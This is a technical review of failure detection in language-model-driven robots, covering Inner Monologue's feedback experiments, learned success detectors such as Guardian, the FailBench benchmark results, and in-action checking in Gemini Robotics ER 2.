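With one object list at the start and no feedback afterward, the arm completed 20% of the runs. Adding only success feedback raised this to 40%, and only updating the object list after each action raised it to 45%. With both, the arm completed 90%, including every stacking run and 80% of the sorting runs.

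Why would two modest improvements add up to such a large one? A hidden object leads to a wrong plan, and noise makes a correct action fail, so a run succeeds only if it gets past both problems. Updating the object list multiplied the success rate by $0.45/0.20 = 2.25$, and success feedback multiplied it by $0.40/0.20 = 2$. If the two effects are independent, using both should give

$$0.20 \times 2.25 \times 2 = 0.90,$$

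which is the observed rate. The exact match is partly luck, since each figure comes from 20 runs. But it fits the failures that Huang and colleagues describe. Without updated lists, the planner left hidden objects out of its plans, and without success feedback, it did not retry failed picks. In the stacking task, a planner that never learns of the hidden block has only a 50% chance of choosing a plan that completes the tower, however good its success detector is.

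### The kitchen, with and without disturbances

The kitchen experiments used PaLM as the planner and compared the results with SayCan. The 120 evaluations covered eight instructions in three families: simple manipulation (such as "pick up a snack"), mobile manipulation (such as throwing away a soda from the table) and tasks with drawers. In the disturbed condition, a person interfered while the robot was carrying out a skill to make it fail. The robot could sometimes recover by trying the skill again, but in other cases it needed a different one.

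| Task family and condition | SayCan | With success feedback | With object and success feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation, undisturbed | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Simple manipulation, disturbed | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Mobile manipulation, undisturbed | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Mobile manipulation, disturbed | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
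| All evaluations together | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Without disturbances, success feedback improved results on only one of the three task families. It helped most when interference made skills fail. In those conditions, SayCan's success rate dropped to 0% on two families, as one would expect when the planner's history never records failures.

Object lists helped most in disturbed mobile manipulation, where success rose from 25% to 75%. The instructions for these tasks often leave the choice of object open (one asks for something to clean up a spill), so a list of the objects present probably helps. The lists did not improve success on disturbed drawer tasks.

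The figures in individual rows are rough. If the 120 evaluations cover all three methods, each cell averages fewer than seven. SayCan's collapse is too large and consistent to dismiss, but a gap like the one between 25.0% and 33.3% could come from a single trial.

### Wrong reports and ignored reports

People wrote the kitchen's object lists by hand, so the robot had human help in reaching 60.4%. Huang and colleagues chose this setup to measure how much very accurate object feedback helps. A learned detector judged success in the kitchen, so 48.7% is the better guide to what the robot could do alone. In simulation, scripts supplied all the feedback. Only the real tabletop experiments used learned perception for both object and success feedback, and even there MDETR started from a list of every object that might appear.

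The appendix reports how well two object detectors would have done in place of the people, based on 10 kitchen episodes. ViLD found 72.0% of the objects present, and 85.7% of the objects it listed were really there. MDETR found 87.5% of the objects present, but only 39.6% of those it listed were really there. A planner relying on ViLD might therefore give up on an apple in plain view, while one relying on MDETR might go after an apple that doesn't exist.

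There is no accuracy figure for the kitchen's success detector, but its design shows that Huang and colleagues worried more about false accepts than false rejects. One network compares images from before and after the skill and estimates the probability that the named skill succeeded. Another uses the same images to guess which skill the robot performed. The detector reports success only if the probability is high enough and the guess matches the named skill. Requiring a match can remove false accepts, but it can also cause false rejects.

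According to the Inner Monologue paper, false rejects by the success detector lead to extra attempts, while false accepts hide the true state from the planner. In the kitchen format, a false accept leaves the same text in the prompt as a real success, so the feedback gives the robot no advantage over SayCan at that step.

Huang and colleagues found that the planner sometimes ignored even correct reports and proposed skills for objects that were not in the scene, but they don't say how often this happened.

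### Whether newer planners use the reports better

Some newer planners respond to failure reports. In *From Language to Action*, the language models tended to replan without help after trying to place an object in an occupied spot or pick one up while already holding another. This observation comes from watching the runs, not from a count.

In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) counted how often models trained for ALFWorld, a household text simulator, repeated actions that had failed. They gave each object-handling action a 30% chance of failing and leaving the household unchanged. The strongest agent, with 7 billion parameters, repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. Its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%, because it usually discovered the problem when a later action was unavailable, but this added 7.4 steps per episode.

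For comparison, a simple script with a fixed search order fell from 100% to 33.6% under the same failures. Adding one rule, to repeat any action that returns "Nothing happens", brought it back to 100%, so the feedback contained what an agent needed to recover. But such failures never occur in ordinary ALFWorld training, so the agents' difficulty may have come more from lack of practice than from lack of ability.

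Very small models can have the reverse fault. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on software tool calls that had failed and would fail again. Among four candidate actions, the probability of choosing the failing call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the error message. Most of the increase came from the models' tendency to copy the text of the failed call from the prompt. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not reduce this tendency, but replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

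The InstructGPT planner in the tabletop experiments was in this size range. A tendency to copy may have helped it, because when a pick fails because of noise, the right response is usually to repeat the last action. Successful retries are therefore weak evidence that a planner can interpret a report. A better test would include failures caused by both slips and closed doors, since repeating the action could work after a slip but not when a door is closed.

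*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) uses a puzzle in which blind repetition is useless. Four moving parts block one another, and the model must work out the hidden order from the results of its moves. In simulation, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials when the reports on its moves were perfectly accurate, and about 2.85 times as many when 40% of the reports were false. Accurate reports probably left it repeating the same sequences of moves, while false ones broke up the loops. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the result shows that a perfect detector is not enough if the planner can't use its reports.

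The program around the planner can also handle part of the response to a failed action. In *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an automatic optimiser rewrites the instructions and code around a planner without changing the planner. One of the rules it found for navigation cancels the rest of the plan after a blocked move, avoids the same direction and replans from the new view. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, success on navigation episodes outside the optimiser's search set rose from 66.0% to 75.3%. The second figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best score on those episodes across the versions tried. The optimiser also changed more than the handling of failures, so the gain may not all come from rules like this one.

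For recent frontier models, the clearest measurement comes from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*. Their agents write a program for a simulated robot, run it, read a report and revise the program, twice in all. Four models started within two points of each other:

| Model | Before feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
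| Claude Opus 5, highest reasoning setting | 45% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% |

Some 2026 models use failure reports well and others hardly benefit from them, even when their first attempts are equally good. These agents revise a program between runs, which gives them more time than a planner choosing its next skill mid-task, so the gains may not carry over fully to Inner Monologue's loop.

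### More informative reports

Chen and colleagues also varied how detailed the reports were, using Opus 5 and starting from programs that succeeded 3% of the time. Success rose to 25% with one report per episode, 36% with a report on each motion and 52% with a report on each skill. The gain was largest when the robot had to hang a wrench on a hook. When the agent was given only the final outcome, it kept revising the last reach and succeeded 7% of the time. Reports on each skill showed that the robot had misjudged the position of the wrench's ring much earlier, and success rose to 90%. But one report per episode did better for dropping syringes into a box, where the final state makes the error obvious, with 90% success against 50%.

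Giving feedback in words, as Inner Monologue does, still seems to be a good choice. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested 12 models that write robot programs and found that text output from the previous attempt helped most of them. Adding raw camera images gave worse results than text alone. The best results came when a separate vision-language model described in words what had changed in the scene. *LERa* (2025) uses a similar step to identify the cause of a failure from a camera image, but the agent must detect the failure first.

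An agent can also look for evidence itself in cases where Inner Monologue would ask a person. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), an agent programs a flying robot that handles objects. After an attempt, the agent writes a short program to get a better view or to touch something and test a guess about what went wrong. With this method, its success rate across six simulated tasks was 75%, compared with 31.7% when it received only the final outcome and 48.3% when it received an execution trace.

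A planner can diagnose some failures but not fix them, because none of the skills on its list would help. If a fault pushes every arm movement slightly to the left, a retry will miss in the same way. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead sends the diagnosis to the robot's controller. Claude Opus 5.5 compares the commanded motion with the actual motion and writes a correction such as "push right, slightly", which the controller has been trained to follow. Under a constant drift, success rose from 9% to 87%. The training was essential. When an untrained controller received corrections as part of its instruction, its success under a random drift fell from 42% to 16%. The robot stands still during each call to Claude, which takes about 8 seconds, and a typical successful episode lasts 55 seconds.

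## Guardian, FailBench and the accuracy of learned success detectors

A planner that reads feedback, as in Inner Monologue, can retry a dropped apple only if the success detector detects the drop. Many recent detectors are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. One such model might judge any task on any robot from an instruction and a camera, without anyone having to train a new detector for each setting. In practice, their accuracy depends heavily on where the recordings come from. Guardian, a detector from December 2025, made a real robot much more reliable in its developers' own tests. But on FailBench, a test from September 2026 with recordings from 14 sources, Guardian did no better on average than the general-purpose model its developers started from.

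### From images to a verdict

The detector's prompt contains an instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", and images of the attempt. Guardian gets images from before and after the action, while other detectors get a whole video or a series of frames. The model then predicts the next piece of text, which is a word for success or failure.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, turns this prediction into a probability. If $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the model's scores for the words "true" and "false", then

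$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T}},$$

where $T$ is a constant that Chen set to 0.9 after comparing the probabilities with known outcomes. (The released version also adds a tiny correction to each score.) Scores of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.90, and anything above 0.5 counts as a success.

The last image is often not enough to show whether a task succeeded, because an apple in the bowl at the end may have been there from the start. On robots and laboratories that were not in its robot training data, RoboJev reached an AUROC of 0.776 from final frames alone and 0.890 from ten frames spread over the attempt.

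### Making failures out of successes

Training a detector requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Letting robots fail on purpose is slow and can be unsafe. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, instead start from successes and spoil them. Their successes come from 52 tasks in RLBench, a simulator, and from BridgeData V2, a collection of real recordings of a robot arm in household scenes. They split each task into subtasks and create failures in three ways:

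- **Plans.** A language model changes one object or one target in a correct plan, or a simple rule reorders the steps, deletes one or inserts one that contradicts another. Deleting "open the fridge" from the plan to fetch an apple would be an example.
- **Simulated executions.** The program changes the robot's actions and runs them again. The gripper may reach the object without closing, miss it slightly, pick up the wrong object, or leave the right one in the wrong place.
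- **Real executions.** Nobody can rerun an old recording, and Pacaud and colleagues considered image-editing models too unreliable physically. They therefore keep the images and change the text, so that a recording of an apple going into a bowl might get the instruction "put the apple next to the bowl". Alternatively, they keep the text and replace the final image with the first one, as if nothing had happened.

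The real part of the dataset therefore contains no deliberate footage of a robot physically failing. It trains the model to detect when the images don't match the instruction or when nothing has changed, but examples of missed grasps come only from the simulator.

The full dataset has 36,876 examples, about half of them successes. The training set contains 30,876 examples (20,188 executions and 10,688 plans), and the rest are for validation and testing.

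Each example also has a reasoning trace, a short written explanation that leads to the verdict. A larger model, InternVL3-38B, wrote these traces from the images, the objects' positions and the reason for the failure. Because it was given the right answer in advance, its traces show a way to justify the verdict but not necessarily a way to reach it. Pacaud and colleagues then fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, for six hours on four H100 chips.

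The resulting detector, Guardian, checks both plans and their execution. To check a plan, it takes the instruction, the plan and an image of the starting scene. To check execution, it takes the overall task, the subtask, and images from before and after. In both cases it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The plan check is learned, unlike a verifier that applies explicit rules, and it can accept a plan with a missing step.

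Reasoning raised average accuracy from 0.80 to 0.83 on executions and from 0.78 to 0.84 on plans, but each verdict took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.68. A version that trained on the reasoning traces but answered directly reached 0.81 on executions and 0.83 on plans with no extra delay, so most of the gain on plans didn't require writing out the reasoning at test time. Accuracy on executions rose more, from 0.74 to 0.83, when the model received each camera view as a separate image instead of all of them pasted into one grid.

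### Guardian's own test results

Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian on three sets of real recordings excluded from its training data. They made one, UR5-Fail, by running a robot system on an arm with three cameras and labelling the results by hand.

| Detector | RoboFail, executions | RoboFail, plans | UR5-Fail, executions | UR5-Fail, plans | RoboVQA, executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
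| Guardian | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Guardian matched or beat GPT-4o in every comparison, but GPT-4o was already an old model, and Guardian's lead on RoboFail's plans was one example out of 30. The comparison with InternVL3-8B before fine-tuning is more informative. Averaged over plans and executions, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.65 to 0.78 on RoboFail, from 0.73 to 0.83 on UR5-Fail and from 0.75 to 0.85 on RoboVQA. At least in these tests, what Guardian learned carried over to new recordings.

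Most of Guardian's errors were false accepts. Across four test sets, it passed 91% of successful executions and caught 76% of failed ones. It caught 96% of the cases where nothing had changed and 86% of those where the gripper didn't close, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. In one example, it detected that a pot had moved to the right burner but missed that the pot was above the burner when it should have been below. A human review of 300 verdicts found that most errors began with a wrong description of the images, so better reasoning from the same description would not have fixed them.

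### Guardian in a robot's control loop

The robot tests used 3D-LOTUS++, in which a language model writes a plan and a separate controller carries out each subtask. Guardian checks the plan and then every subtask. When it reports a failure, the system replans using Guardian's reasoning as a hint, with at most three retries.

In simulation, average success over ten tasks rose from 45% to 54%. On a real arm, Pacaud and colleagues tried three tasks (putting food in a box, arranging fruit on plates and stacking cups), each 20 times normally and 20 times with a person moving or swapping objects during the attempt. Adding up the three tasks gives these totals:

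| Detector in the loop | Normal | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, not fine-tuned | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Fine-tuned, without reasoning | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

With disturbances, Guardian raised the success rate from 15% to 63%. Almost any detector that triggers retries would produce some of that gain, since even the untuned model reached 42%. Both had the same number of retries available, so Guardian's lead over the untuned model should mostly reflect better verdicts. Guardian checked both plans and subtasks, so these trials don't show how much each check contributed.

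In normal conditions, the untuned model lowered the number of successful trials from 34 to 28. Pacaud and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. When nobody interferes, the model has fewer failures to catch, so false rejects matter more.

### FailBench

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts for *FailBench* from 14 public sources (12 real and two simulated) and tested 13 detectors on them. They used the sources' own labels, but inspected about a quarter of the sample by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous. Nearly three-quarters of the failures (848 of 1,176, by the counts for each source) were accidental, meaning that a robot controller or a human operator tried to do the task and failed. In most of the rest, people acted out a mistake or created the failure after recording. All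 the failures are in execution, so *FailBench* doesn't test Guardian's plan check.

The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. Ordinary accuracy can be very misleading here, as the detector RoboFAC-7B shows. Its developers reported 80.6% on a test set in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it reported failure for all 30 failures and for 28 of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

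$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{30} + \frac{2}{30}\right) = 0.53,$$

barely above guessing. With the original mix of successes and failures, the same behaviour would score 81%.

This table gives several detectors' average scores and their scores on four of the sources. The first two, bdv2fail and ur5fail, come from Guardian's developers. In phail, a real arm moves items between bins, and in reassemble, a person steers an arm through assembly tasks.

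| Detector | Average | bdv2fail | ur5fail | phail | reassemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| InternVL3-8B (Guardian before fine-tuning) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
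| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even the best detector is wrong about a quarter of the time, and a long task needs many checks. All five detectors built specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

Gemini 3 Flash is no longer a leading model, but newer ones don't seem to have solved the problem. Chen tested several on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that RoboJev had not trained on. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 77.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The recordings were different from FailBench's, and the models saw only four frames of each, so they might do better with more.

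FailBench covers only tabletop arms with two-fingered grippers, which excludes mobile kitchen robots like SayCan's. Only 98 attempts use two arms. Its labels record only success or failure, so it doesn't measure whether a detector can identify what went wrong.

### Good at home, poor elsewhere

Fine-tuning raised Guardian's score on bdv2fail from 0.56 to 0.85, the best of any detector on that source, but lowered its score on phail from 0.73 to 0.50. Across all sources except the two from its developers, Guardian averages 0.60, compared with 0.64 for its base model.

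Guardian's balanced accuracy on the phail source is 0.500, which means that it must have given the same verdict on all 80 attempts, assuming it answered every time. The source has 13 successes and 67 failures. If Guardian judged $a$ of the successes and $b$ of the failures correctly, its balanced accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(a/13 + b/67)$. This equals 0.500 to three decimal places only if $67a + 13b = 871$, and the only solutions are $a = 13, b = 0$ and $a = 0, b = 67$. The verdict was probably "success", because Guardian's errors across FailBench hardly overlap with those of RoboFAC-7B, which nearly always answers "failure". Of the 67 failures, 61 are timeouts, which may look like a robot that is working normally but hasn't finished.

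The drop may also be partly due to the input format. Guardian trained on images from before and after one short subtask. Only two FailBench sources, bdv2fail and ur5fail, use that format, while the other twelve provide video, often of a whole task. Results on RoboFail suggest that this difference matters. Guardian's accuracy was 0.86 when Pacaud and colleagues tested it on single subtasks from RoboFail, but it caught only 30% of the failures when FailBench used 30 whole episodes from the same dataset. FailBench therefore doesn't separate the effect of an unfamiliar format from that of unfamiliar robots and tasks. Guardian might do much better than 0.63 if developers first cut long recordings into subtasks.

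Other specialised detectors have the same problem, though. All five in FailBench scored below their own base models, by 0.2 to 8.8 points. One comes from *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), which also created failure examples by pairing successful recordings with the wrong instructions. Its detector reached about 90% accuracy on simulated tasks like those in its training data, but only 56% to 62% on real recordings. Training the detector's final layers on real examples raised this to as much as 74%. Its FailBench average was 0.50.

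RoboJev is much larger, with 27 billion parameters, and trained on 52,598 episodes. On a type of robot from its training data, it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy, compared with 88.1% for its base model given the same images. On unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it reached 78.2% and the base model 79.4%. Chen had even tried to prevent this kind of loss by penalising the model during training for drifting away from its original answers on some of the data. A version without the penalty had an AUROC of 0.847 on the unfamiliar recordings, compared with 0.890 with it and 0.900 for the base model. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

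RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable. The average gap between its predicted probability and the actual success rate grew from 0.03 on the familiar robot to 0.15 on the unfamiliar ones. A developer would need some labelled local recordings just to choose a sensible threshold.

### Why Guardian still helps its own robot

How can a detector that averages 0.63 raise a robot's success rate so much? Suppose a subtask succeeds with probability $q$. The detector catches a share $d$ of failures and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of successes, and every rejection leads to one new attempt, which also succeeds with probability $q$. The chance of ending with a success is then

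$$q(1-r) + \left[qr + (1-q)d\right]q = q + q(1-q)(d-r).$$

The difference $d-r$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the retry doesn't improve success when balanced accuracy is 0.50. With the rates from Guardian's own tests ($d = 0.76$ and $r = 0.09$), the retry raises a subtask's success rate from 60% to about 76%.

A detector's usefulness to a robot depends mainly on its accuracy on that robot's own attempts, not on its average over 13 other sources. The control loop gave Guardian the kind of input it had trained on, a short subtask with images from before and after. The arm and controller were also the ones used for ur5fail, where fine-tuning had raised Guardian's FailBench score from 0.58 to 0.74. The disturbances involved moving and swapping objects, so they probably produced many failures that Guardian detects well, such as handling the wrong object. If Guardian accepted every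 attempt, as it probably did on phail, it would never trigger a retry and the robot would gain nothing.

The formula underestimates the harm from false rejects. It implies that a detector does no harm as long as $d$ is greater than $r$, but the untuned model made the real robot perform worse in normal conditions. A false reject can do more than waste an attempt, because repeating a subtask that has already worked can undo it, for example by knocking over a stacked cup. *RESCUE* (2026) also found that detectors that raise an alarm during an attempt can do more harm than good overall, even if they score well on detection.

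FailBench didn't test any detector in a control loop, so its ranking can't show which detector would help a given robot most. A developer could find out by labelling a few dozen of that robot's attempts and comparing the detectors on them.

### Why contact is hard to see

The worst scores among FailBench's real sources came from reassemble, where an arm fits parts into a standard task board. The 13 detectors averaged 0.52 there, and none exceeded 0.60 in the main test. (In later runs, Gemma-4-31B reached 0.61 on the same images, but with 124 attempts this is well within the noise.)

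An apple on the floor instead of in the bowl is easy to see because it covers many pixels. A peg that stops a millimetre short of being fully in its hole is harder to see, because the difference may be only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace and the gripper often blocks the view. A closed gripper can also look the same whether it holds a thin object or nothing. More cameras don't necessarily help. In one attempt from ur5fail, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded.

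Navasardyan and colleagues checked the errors by hand and found that detectors mostly noticed when the robot had handled the wrong object, but mostly missed slipped grasps and grippers that had closed on nothing. They followed no fixed protocol and didn't count the cases. They also suggest another explanation for reassemble: judging it may require knowledge of that particular board.

A camera can sometimes show contact, however. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that SuccessVQA, an early detector, kept about 90% balanced accuracy on a real gear-insertion task when the camera moved to a new angle. SuccessVQA had been trained on that kind of task, whereas FailBench's detectors were tested on an unfamiliar one.

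Another option is to add sensors. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force, concludes that vision alone can't reliably determine contact when conditions are uncertain or changing. In robot-control experiments, *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) found higher success on three contact-rich tasks with touch sensors than with an extra wrist camera, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. Neither work tested success detectors. Four of FailBench's sources include force or audio recordings, but the detectors received only images and text, so how much these signals would help is still unknown.

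### Cropping and voting

If the evidence of success or failure is in a small part of the image, showing the detector only that part may help. Navasardyan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the instruction, and asked it to draw a box around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. They then cropped the video from fixed cameras to that box and had Gemini judge the attempt as before.

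Cropping raised average balanced accuracy by about 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts but spoiled 160 others. It raised the score by 10.7 points on a simulated source with a wide view and small objects, but lowered it by 4.5 points on phail. On reassemble, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59. In a test with Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the box worked almost as well as cropping, and enlarging the cropped image worked less well. This suggests that cropping helps by removing distractions, since it doesn't add any detail to the view of a peg.

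A majority vote among the three best detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and roughly tripled the cost. These scores pool all the attempts, so they differ slightly from the averages over sources. All three detectors were wrong on 134 of the 2,197 attempts. If detectors with their scores of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.69 made errors independently, all three would be wrong on only about 42 attempts, and a majority would be right about 82% of the time. On reassemble, the vote scored 0.55, because combining detectors can't supply evidence that none of them can detect.

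### A bias towards success

Many learned detectors accept failures more often than they reject successes, and Li and colleagues collected several examples. The observer in RoboTwin 2.0 accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. The evaluator in Thea was correct at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, but all its errors were false accepts.

The reasoning Gemma-4-31B wrote before its verdicts gives some idea of how this happens. In Appendix B of FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues describe cases in which the model identified the uncertain detail and then answered "success" anyway. One trace, about a failed stack, ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another attempt, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl and the apple appeared in no later frame, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. These examples come from an informal reading of one model's output, so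 they do not show how common the bias is.

In the same appendix, Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its verdict was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. The abstract treats this as evidence that more reasoning doesn't reduce the bias, but the comparison can't show that. Hard cases probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, and nobody varied the amount of reasoning on the same attempts. Guardian, by contrast, was slightly more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning.

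Not all detectors are biased towards success. The specialised detectors RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answered "failure" almost regardless of the recording, and RoboJev's probabilities on unfamiliar robots were often too low. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the training data and the prompt. Li and colleagues describe a detector that accepted 26.1% of failures on one pick-and-place task. Rewording its instruction reduced this to 0% on the same clips, but the detector then rejected 31.2% of the successes.

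A detector can also become less reliable as the robot gets better. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studies a simulated arm that places a cube on another cube or in a tray. In one kind of failure, the gripper is still holding the cube just above its target. Improving the arm's controller raised success from 66.8% to 97.0% and made such failures much rarer. But the unchanged detector accepted 50.0% of the remaining ones as successes, up from 31.1%. A larger share of them happened with the cube below the rim of the tray, where the detector had accepted 148 of 160 failures in a separate test.

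False accepts do the most damage when a system stores them and builds on them. In the SEAR benchmark, which Li and colleagues also describe, a coding agent practised simulated robot tasks and had to make its own success detector. In one run, the agent calibrated its detector on 16 episodes. The detector then marked 699 later attempts as successful, and 91% of those judgements were wrong. Each one ended the attempt and was stored in the agent's memory as a fact. The agent finished with a score of 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

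## Gemini Robotics ER 2, SAFE and failure detection during an action

The detectors in FailBench assess an attempt after it has ended, which is soon enough to retry a missed grasp but too late to stop pouring before a cup overflows. Two other designs check for failure while the robot is still moving. In Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, the planner uses live video to assess how the current step is going. SAFE, a detector from 2025, computes a failure score from the internal activations of the model that moves the robot.

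Gemini Robotics ER 2 and SAFE both work with an action model (or vision-language-action model), which takes camera images and a short instruction, such as "pick up the apple", and outputs motor commands. It replaces SayCan's fixed list of skills and accepts any instruction, though it will fail at some.

### How the planner became the judge

The design goes back to a pair of models from September 2025, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025). The planner, ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning"), breaks a request into steps, calls the action model as a tool, and decides when each step is finished.

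The team tested this system on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot and sorted the failed subtasks by cause. For comparison, they ran it with a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner.

| Cause of the failed subtask | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
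| Action model did not complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Errors in success detection caused the fewest failures in both columns. But these percentages are the share of subtasks that failed because of such errors, which is different from a false-accept rate.

A judge that works during an action also has to be fast. The Gemini Robotics Team tested this by replaying recordings of robots at five frames per second and simulating the delay before each answer. For each frame, the team used the latest answer available by then as the verdict. If an apple slipped from a robot's grip during the two seconds a model took to answer, the answer "still holding it" would count as wrong until a newer one arrived. The team found that many models answered so slowly that their verdicts were out of date.

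ER 1.6 followed in April 2026. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe success detection as the choice between retrying a step and moving on. The main improvement was in combining several camera views. ER 2 then replaced still images with continuous video for success detection. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, this lets the model detect spills, slips and misalignments during a step. It can also plan the next step while the action model carries out the current one.

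### What Google measured for ER 2

Hansen and Xu report results from two tests, both run by Google. In one, progress classification, the model assigns each frame of a video to one of five levels of completion, from 0–20% to 80–100%. ER 2 was right 57.4% of the time, while random guessing would score 20%. Google reports that its earlier models and competing models scored lower.

Some errors, such as confusing 40–60% with 60–80%, are probably harmless. Calling a failed attempt nearly complete is much worse, but a single accuracy figure weights both errors equally. The top level also includes tasks that are almost done. A jar with its lid resting on top and one with its lid screwed tight could both belong there, so even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can tell when to stop.

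The second test, moment finding, is closer to what a robot needs. The model has to find the frame in which a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 reached 91.3% accuracy, with a mean error of 0.96 seconds. Hansen and Xu don't explain in the text how close an answer had to be to count as correct. The mean also doesn't show whether the model was early or late, which matters because stopping a second late may spill coffee, while stopping a second early only leaves the cup a little low. The 0.96 seconds covers only the error in locating the event in the video, not any delay before the robot reacts.

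Moment finding can also serve as success detection. The example prompt in Google's developer guide *Video understanding* asks for the time at which the task was successfully completed, or a null value if it never was. Returning a time for a failed attempt would be a false accept, and returning null for a successful one would be a false reject. But neither error rate can be calculated from the 91.3% without knowing how many of the test videos showed failures. If every test video contained the event, the test could not have revealed any false accepts.

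Google tested success detection directly, but the release post gives the scores only in a chart. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers readers to the post's charts for results and procedures, and gives no false-accept rate or test design of its own. In the card, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation.

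An independent estimate would have to come from a test like FailBench, where the best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. FailBench did not include ER 2. ER 2 is built on the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and has extra training for robotics, so it may well do better, but extra training doesn't always help on unfamiliar recordings, as the results for FailBench's specialised detectors show.

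### How external is this check?

ER 2 is the planner, and it also judges whether an action has failed, using evidence from outside the planner. How much this overlap matters depends on the kind of failure. ER 2 doesn't produce the motor commands, so it is evaluating another model's output when it checks whether the arm has grasped the apple. But if it checks whether the apple was the right object to pick up, it is evaluating its own decision.

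Even the separation from the action model may be incomplete. In the 2025 system, Google built both models from the Gemini family and then fine-tuned them on different data (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*), so they could share some weaknesses in reading images.

Fresh video can correct a wrong forecast. If the apple slips, somebody moves the bowl or the fridge door swings shut, the camera can show it, whereas a planner that only reread its own plan would miss it. In one example, a water bottle slipped from the right hand of a humanoid robot running Gemini Robotics 1.5 and landed near its left hand. The next line of the action model's written reasoning was to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

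Video helps much less when the planner has misunderstood what it sees or what the owner wants. Suppose ER 2 mistakes a tomato for an apple. It directs the arm to the tomato, sees the same tomato in the gripper, and may well conclude that the robot is holding the apple. Similarly, if it misreads a weather forecast and leaves the rain jacket out of a suitcase, the video will show a suitcase packed as planned.

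These examples are inferences from the design. Google's figures don't show how often the two roles make the same mistake. In the table of failed subtasks, planning errors and success-detection errors both fell when ER 1.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the idea that planning and success detection depend on the same abilities, but it doesn't show that they fail together in the same subtask. A better test would compare ER 2's false accepts with those of an unrelated model on videos of attempts in which ER 2 had chosen the wrong action. Neither the release post nor the model card reports such a test.

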